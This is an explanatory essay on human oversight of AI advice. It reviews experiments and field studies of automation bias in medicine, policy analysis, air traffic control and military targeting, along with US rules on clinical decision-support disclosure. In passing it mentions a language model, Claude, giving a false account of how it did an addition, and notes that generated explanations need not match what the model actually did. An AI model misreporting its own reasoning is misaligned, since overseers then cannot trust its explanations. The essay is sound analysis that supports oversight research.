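| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones. The changes between rows are more informative than the gaps.

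Sources alone made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by 16 points. An explanation alone made people accept more answers of both kinds. The increase was larger for correct answers, which widened the gap by six points, but with this many participants that change could easily be due to chance. When Theta was wrong and sources were already shown, adding an explanation raised acceptance from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit.

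People also asked fewer questions when they saw an explanation. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. A physician who reads a good paragraph about bleeding risk may likewise see no need to ask when the laboratory took the blood sample.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, either. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of this gap. Those who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, which is discouraging because Kim and colleagues had found all the links to be real, relevant and generally accurate, and the citations that research agents produce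 are often much worse.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer on Brazil put its population at around 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference may be partly due to the particular questions. If the difference is real, a developer who makes a model's explanations more consistent without making its answers more accurate will remove one of the few warnings that readers notice.

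### Wrong advice to physicians

Physicians know far more about their patients' diseases than the public knows about capercaillies, so they might be better at resisting bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

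The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. One group could see the original recommendations, and the other could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Reviewers scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case.

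Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial conditions may have been less demanding than those on a ward. The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists fatigue and time pressure in a busy clinic among the factors that can worsen automation bias.

However, the trial compared flawed advice with correct advice and had no group without advice. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from correct advice helping one group, not from flawed advice harming the other. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that gives clearer evidence of harm. In it, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell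 from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even inexperienced radiologists would surely rate more than a fifth of mammograms correctly without help, so the wrong suggestions must have misled them.

Unlike those two experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help, using 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In some cases they also saw an AI model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some models, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. As explanations, some clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas on the chest X-ray that supposedly drove the prediction.

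| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians who read them critically a reason to reject the prediction. Few seem to have done so. Adding heat maps improved results by about two points over the biased model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps may help a little, but they did not come close to cancelling the harm from the biased models.

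*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Some favourable results come from studies that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, as the paper acknowledges. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians agree with the advice more often will improve their accuracy.

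### A warning light instead of an argument

A follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a different kind of help. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and the average of ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

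The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so physicians could not use it to decide which recommendations to doubt. They could use the traffic light for this if the three models rated the flawed recommendations lower. The light is therefore the more likely cause of the improvement, but the trial tested the two together, so their effects can't be separated. The light gives no reasons, and it helps only if the three models do not share the first model's mistake. The physicians also could not question the assistant. According to Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registry entry for the trial, they read text that the researchers had generated in advance.

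### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

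How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one of the pooled experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would make very capable systems hard to oversee, because a user who is much less accurate than the system will struggle to identify its rare errors.

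In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the results of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

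That result doesn't show that explanations helped anyone find errors. If the AI is usually right, people can do better just by accepting more of its answers, as in the hypothetical version of the CSIRO study with a 95% accurate system. The researchers also call the analysis exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways that affect performance. They personally checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

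### Experiments where people did reject more errors

Explanations have helped in some experiments, including one with operators of unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), 30 participants directed air, ground and sea vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans and recommended one. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence made the recommendation wrong.

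The agent's display had three levels of detail. At the lowest, operators saw only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its predicted outcomes and uncertainties. With more information, operators more often accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones, without taking longer. Their trust in the agent and the acceptance gap both increased, whereas in the CSIRO study trust rose as the gap shrank.

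The difference may be that these operators could check the agent's reasons against mission information it had not taken into account. If the agent showed that it had chosen a plan for its speed, an operator who knew that the commander wanted to avoid detection could see the problem. The reasons also matched the plans because the researchers had designed both, whereas a language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to match its output. The study was also small, with 30 participants.

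Explanations can help people catch an AI's errors when they make its answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people check an answer when the benefit of getting it right outweighs the effort of checking. In five studies with a total of 731 participants, people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were hard to follow did not help as much. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

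Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some committed to a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation.

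But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Committing to an answer first also does not always prevent overreliance. In the study by He and colleagues, participants committed first, and explanations still made them more likely to follow wrong predictions.

### Does an explanation have to make checking easier?

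Fok and Weld propose that these results are mixed because an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Finding the way through a large maze takes a long time, but if an AI highlights a path, a person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects that influenced it. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the AI, the review could go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read all of it to check the classification.

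On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would still be useful because it lets the reader check the sum.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Together they did better in all five experiments where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation.

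Fok and Weld's split is suspiciously neat, because they classified the experiments after the results were public and, as they acknowledge, whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of degree. Later experiments are a fairer test. The CSIRO paragraphs quoted the article, so people could check answers against them. These people had the same acceptance gap as people with the full article and needed 28% less time. The explanations gave people an argument but nothing to check it against, and the gap shrank. Theta's sources allowed verification and widened the gap, while its explanations alone had no clear effect on it. Even the contradictory explanation about Brazil fits the split, because it included the two numbers that refuted its answer.

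The theory is less reliable for predicting that verifiable explanations will help. In Kim and colleagues' study, three fifths of participants had links that would have let them check Theta's answers but never opened one. Payment and cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance without making answers easier to check, so users' willingness to check also matters.

An explanation could also help users who can't verify the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system would do this by highlighting sensible words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. The traffic light worked similarly, although it wasn't an explanation. A language model's explanations would have to look worse when its answer was wrong to help in this way, but Kim and colleagues' participants rated Theta's explanations as equally good justifications whether its answers were right or wrong.

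Some answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, can't be verified at the time by any explanation. Others can be verified in only one direction. If the highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out by another path. Fok and Weld also predict that a path will stop being useful if the question changes from whether there is a way out to which of three exits is nearest, because a person would need to compare the shortest paths to all three. They did not test this, but the apixaban assistant has much the same problem.

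If the assistant explains the dose rule, the physician can verify it in a minute. She may then accept 5 mg with more confidence, although she has checked only the rule, which was never in doubt. An explanation that read "creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, from a sample taken three months ago" would let her check the creatinine value, which could be out of date.

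## How do professionals question AI outputs in real work?

Most of the people in those experiments had no patient waiting and would not have to answer for a mistake. In field studies, researchers observe professionals in real work and can see whether they question an AI system's output during an ordinary shift, how they do it, and what makes them stop. It is harder to tell from these studies whether the questioning improved decisions, because researchers often never learn which judgements were right and the departments they compare usually differ in several ways at once.

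### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists at a teaching hospital in a large American city. The researchers watched them work for more than 500 hours over ten months and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists belonged to three departments, each with its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks and gave results without reasons. In every department, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result. The result differed from their opinion in most of the cases observed.

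| | Chest | Breast | Children's bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's result | Circles around possible nodules on a CT scan | Shapes around suspected cancers on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| What the radiologist could check it against | Many thin image slices with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms and the medical history | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
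| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Examined the marked area closely and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Looked at the same images again and kept the original opinion |

Only the chest radiologists regularly did what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation, working out how the AI's claim relates to one's own. When the tool circled a spot, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued, like a blood vessel, or stopped abruptly, like a nodule. They also changed the contrast and checked whether the spot had grown since an earlier scan. One radiologist did this for three circles he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another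 found that two circled spots were parts of the ribs or other bones.

The CT tool could not explain its output, so the radiologists re-examined the scan instead. They could do this because a circle on a CT image marks a particular place, and the scan held more evidence about that place than they had used the first time. This fits Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from AI advice they can verify. A bone age of "11 years 8 months" did not direct the children's radiologists to any particular part of the X-ray. They wanted to know whether the bone-age tool relied on the wrist bones, which some of them considered less dependable than the fingers. Software that could highlight the influential parts of the X-ray existed for this tool, but the hospital had not installed it.

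Interrogating the AI's results took extra time, which the study describes but does not measure. One chest radiologist said it was worth the time. Another put a case aside while she waited for AI results that had failed to load, and only reluctantly finished the report without them. In the breast department, even one more minute per patient would have added over an hour and a half to a day with 100 patients. The radiologists there had already seen most of the scars and calcium deposits that the tool marked and had judged them harmless. They also would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had left a worrying area unmarked.

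Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: whether the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The study can't separate the effects of these factors, because the chest department had the advantage on more than one of them. It also can't show that the chest radiologists made better diagnoses, since the researchers had no long-term record of which patients had cancer. But it shows that professionals can fail to question an AI by ignoring it, whereas laboratory studies mostly focus on people who accept too much of what an AI tells them.

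### Nurses who had to explain a score

In the chest department, one person both questioned the result and made the diagnosis. Duke University Hospital divided these tasks when it introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. The system used a neural network to analyze each patient's health record and estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment matters. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician about high-risk patients.

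In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied how staff used Sepsis Watch. The system gave a score without reasons, but physicians wanted to know why a patient was at risk, so nurses looked through the patient's chart before calling them. Nurses also learned to choose a good moment to call, and had to persuade doctors who were senior to them and did not always welcome the interruption.

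The nurse's explanation was a justification in the sense used earlier. If she reported a fever and a rising heart rate, the physician could check both, although something else might have raised the score. This arrangement gives someone who knows medicine time to look at the evidence before a decision is made. However, a nurse who has to explain a high score may look harder for signs of sepsis than for signs that the score is wrong. *Repairing Innovation* is a qualitative study, so it can show how nurses did this work but not how many false alarms they stopped.

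### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks the officers' work. It runs whenever an officer finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell that officers can ignore. Red opens a window that they must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

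Officers had to request advice from an earlier version of the tool. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. The new version gives advice automatically. If the officer changes the record, the tool checks it again and may replace red with yellow or green.

Penda tracked the share of visits in which an officer's last alert of any kind was still red. For comparison, it also ran the tool for some officers without showing them the alerts. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues as coaches, and told each officer how her rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

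This shows that training and management can affect whether people act on an alert as much as the alert itself does. But the measure rewards officers for clearing red alerts, so an officer who rejects a mistaken alert gets a worse score than one who obeys it. One officer complained that the tool flagged her injections even after she had documented that the patient couldn't keep medicine down.

Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool. The table shows the share of visits in which they found an error for each final colour.

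| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not tests. A third of the treatments that ended in green still contained an error, so a green tick was a poor reason to stop checking. The physicians' ratings were also imprecise. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only slightly to moderately better than chance on whether there was an error.

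Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their visits took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0), and the gap was largest in visits where the tool ran many times. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, and several of its staff co-authored it.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), examined the officers' responses more closely. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore rejected at least 150 alerts that the panel considered at least mostly safe and appropriate, even if they also rejected all 82 of the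 others.

The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Officers may have had good reasons that they didn't record, so this figure may make their questioning look worse than it was. Partial adherence is also hard to interpret, because an officer may have weighed each suggestion separately or just done the quick ones. The trial included only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, too few to show much about how well officers catch bad advice.

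The trial found no significant effect on patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits with the tool in the first study may be avoidable.

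Michigan Public (2026) reports a case where a clinical officer did act. Njeri, who works in Nairobi, listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and told the reporter she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Like the chest radiologists, Njeri didn't need to know how the model reached its advice, because she could examine the patient.

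### Alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have worked with automated warnings for much longer. Conflict alert software projects aircraft paths and warns the controller when two aircraft are likely to come too close. It is conventional software, but as with red alerts in a clinic, a controller who sees many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined whether frequent false alerts make controllers less responsive to true ones in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). They analysed radar records from 495 alerts at American control centres and classified nearly half as false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly. Often the controller had already changed an aircraft's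 path before the alert sounded.

Controllers could tell true alerts from false ones because they were already following the same aircraft on radar. They depended more on the software when a conflict was hard to picture, for example because of the angle of the flight paths or a change in height. Its mistakes would also have been hardest to spot in those cases. The records cover only what controllers did, so a controller may have carefully rejected an unanswered alert or given it no attention.

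### An assistant with links to the page

The users of these tools could check results against a scan, a patient or a radar screen. Policy analysts usually have to check an answer against documents, and the World Bank built an assistant called AVA to make that easier. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, describe how it works:

1. Staff select the documents, now more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Software splits them into paragraphs and table cells, and gives each one a permanent label.
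2. When a user asks a question, AVA divides it into smaller questions and searches the reports for passages on each.
3. A language model drafts an answer and ties each claim to a passage.
4. A second model checks the draft. It computes the share of claims with direct support in the reports, and how well independent sources agree.
5. If either score is too low, AVA declines to answer, explains what evidence is missing, and suggests another way to ask. Otherwise, the user gets an answer with links that open the report at the highlighted passage.

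Before the user sees the answer, AVA computes the share of claims with support, which is in effect citation recall. A claim from an out-of-date report would still pass this check.

Karnatak and colleagues studied AVA from May to August 2025, with more than 2,200 users in 116 countries. When the library held about 50 reports, AVA declined 40–70% of questions. After the library grew to over 4,000 reports, AVA declined fewer than 10%. The drop shows that refusals depended on what the library covered, as the designers intended, but it doesn't show that AVA declined the right questions, since a system that guessed more often would also refuse less.

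Of the 118 users who answered the final survey, 82% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. These respondents were a small minority of those who had received access, and may have been the most satisfied. In a separate in-app survey of 100 people, 65% found the citations relevant. People with access to AVA reported saving no more time than people still waiting for it. Those who came back for several sessions reported saving more, but the result was not significant at the usual 5% level, and it may reflect that people who find a tool useful are more likely to return.

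The main measures from AVA's logs were how often it declined to answer, how many documents each answer cited (five on average) and whether users came back. None of these shows how often users opened a source, since an answer with five citations counts the same whether the analyst reads all five or none. In 20 interviews, users gave the World Bank's name and the page links as reasons to trust AVA. But a link can reassure someone who never clicks on it, and interviews can't show whether people trusted AVA's correct answers more than its wrong ones.

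The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Most everyday searches don't justify checking sources, and an analyst who has to defend a report should check more often. But most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source either. An organisation that relies on its staff to check citations should therefore log how often staff open the cited sources, and for which answers.

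### When there is no time to ask

Military commanders may have seconds to decide whether to act on an AI recommendation. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army staff, illustrated this with a hypothetical example at a conference in New Delhi, The New Indian Express reports. A sensor detects movement in an area where only enemy troops should be, and an AI system recommends a strike. The commander pauses and asks, "What does the system not know?" In this example, the system has no information about a civilian evacuation in the same area.

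This question is about the assumption that anyone moving there is a soldier. The system can't answer it from its own data. A language model might list civilians among the things that could be wrong, but the commander would still have to contact someone who knew about the evacuation, so the question is useful only if there is time to do that.

Shinghal also explained why a commander might not pause. If he strikes and the system was wrong, he is responsible for the deaths, but if he waits and the target escapes, others may ask why he ignored the system. His superiors can easily see the second kind of mistake because there is a record of the recommendation he did not follow.

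A team can run out of time to check targets even when no single target is urgent. Suppose a team reviews 80 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes. If new software raises the number to 480 and the team stays the same size, it has one minute for each. It could do a six-minute check on only one target in six. A person still approves every strike, but most are approved without a proper check. The breast radiologists were in a similar position with their 100 patients a day.

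Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Military Times, which published the article, tagged it with the name of a school in Minab, Iran, and linked it to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in that country. The tag and link connect the strike to the debate about AI targeting, but they are not evidence that an AI system helped choose the target. To establish whether one did, investigators would need to know how the building came to be on a target list, which data described it and how old they were, whether any software recommended it, and what the person who approved the strike could see.

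Official findings exist for an older case, in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot's software, which did not use machine learning, classified objects by features of their flight, such as speed and path, and recommended or carried out a response.

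A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming for them. According to the board, the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

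A 2005 review of the Patriot's performance by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software, which ran largely automatically because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. But many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq, and the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify one. At a rate of one fatal error per million observations, five million observations would produce five fatal errors.

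The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but control alone might not have saved the Tornado. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the air traffic around them. They could have refused to fire, but they had very little to check the software's output against.

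## What must a user be able to ask, by law and by standard?

Rules on AI decision support require developers, and sometimes the organisations that use their systems, to supply certain information, but they rarely give users a right to question an output. Whether a physician can find out how old a blood test is may therefore depend on what the developer had to disclose. Disclosure is unusually important under US medical law because the FDA can regulate decision support software more strictly if a professional can't check its recommendations.

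### Independent review in US medical law

The FDA regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and the maker of a device may need the agency's clearance before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
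3. It supports a health professional's decisions, not a patient's.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers can use other methods that still let the professional review the basis for a recommendation. Software that fails a criterion is still legal but counts as a device. Any tool that analyses scans fails, so the chest radiologists' CT tool would be a device no matter how well it explained its circles.

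The apixaban assistant could well be exempt. A single creatinine result counts as medical information, and the FDA's examples of exempt software include recommendations on a drug that follow its current label. The agency generally expects software to offer options instead of one directive, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. That leaves the fourth criterion, for which the FDA recommends that developers provide the following:

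| Information | Where it can appear | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Software or labelling | For physicians who treat adults with atrial fibrillation |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them, and the data quality needed | Software or labelling | Age, weight and creatinine |
| How the developer built and validated the software, including its data and study results | Software or labelling | The dose rule, the training data, and how often the doses were right in tests |
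| Facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | The output itself | "Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL; no medication list in the chart" |

Labelling includes manuals, so the physician may never see most of this information while she is prescribing.

A developer could follow these recommendations and still not show the user that the blood test is three months old. The FDA suggests giving the date or version of a clinical guideline but doesn't mention the date of a laboratory result. A creatinine of 1.2 from three months ago is not missing, corrupted or unexpected. A careful developer might still set a maximum age for the sample as a data quality requirement.

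The recommendations on confidence are also about the software in general. The physician can learn from validation studies how often the assistant was right across many patients. The FDA does not ask for a confidence figure for her patient, or for evidence that any figure on the screen is well calibrated.

Generative models fit this scheme less well than rule-based programs do. The FDA considers it helpful for professionals to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. MYCIN could have printed this explanation from its history tree, but a language model would generate it, and the FDA recommends no test of whether the generated explanation matches what the model did. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the 6 January version, since replaced, did not specifically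 mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner had presented it as a way to promote AI. The current version lists AI and machine learning among the methods a developer might summarise.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that drafts a radiology report with a specific diagnosis would be treated as a device if nobody could verify that its information came from well-understood and accepted sources. This could be a bigger problem for generative models. By the same reasoning, an assistant that retrieves the apixaban label could be exempt, while one that recommends a dose from its training data might not be, because the developer can't show where the dose came from.

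### When there is no time to review

The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Several of its examples contrast similar tools:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
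|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

The FDA has not drawn a clear line between the two columns. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision left open when a decision counts as time-critical.

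The FDA also judges urgency by the software's purpose, not by how busy its user is. Choosing a long-term dose of apixaban isn't urgent, so the assistant could pass. But a physician with 30 orders to sign before noon may have no more time to review the basis for a recommendation than she would in an emergency. Regulating an urgent tool as a device doesn't give its user more time either, but it lets the FDA examine the tool's performance, which is useful because the user can't do much checking herself.

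### Model cards in US health records

Another set of US rules covered AI tools that came with electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for these systems, but eligible providers need certified systems to earn higher Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

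The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive AI tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

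The resulting document, often called a model card, covered the tool's output, intended uses, unsuitable uses, training and test data, known risks and validation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to read a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

A model card describes a tool, not its output for one patient. The physician could use it to find out whether the training data included patients over 80, but not to find the date of her patient's blood test. It is more useful for revealing assumptions that developers have built into the model. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure their medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower, and the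 algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A physician could check every value in a patient's record without learning that the score was based on cost, but an honest description of the output should include that fact.

In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to abolish the model card requirement. California's letter lists its four reasons:

- Most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the information.
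- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies that sell AI for healthcare don't have to provide model cards.
- Removing the requirement would reduce the burden on developers and so promote innovation.

The department also claimed that no public evidence showed a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, objected in February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since 2022. Many replied that they knew little about how vendors had built the tools and relied on their assurances that the tools were unbiased. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. Bonta argued that if clinicians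 found model cards hard to use, the government should improve them. He added that federal law requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and that doing so is harder without the cards.

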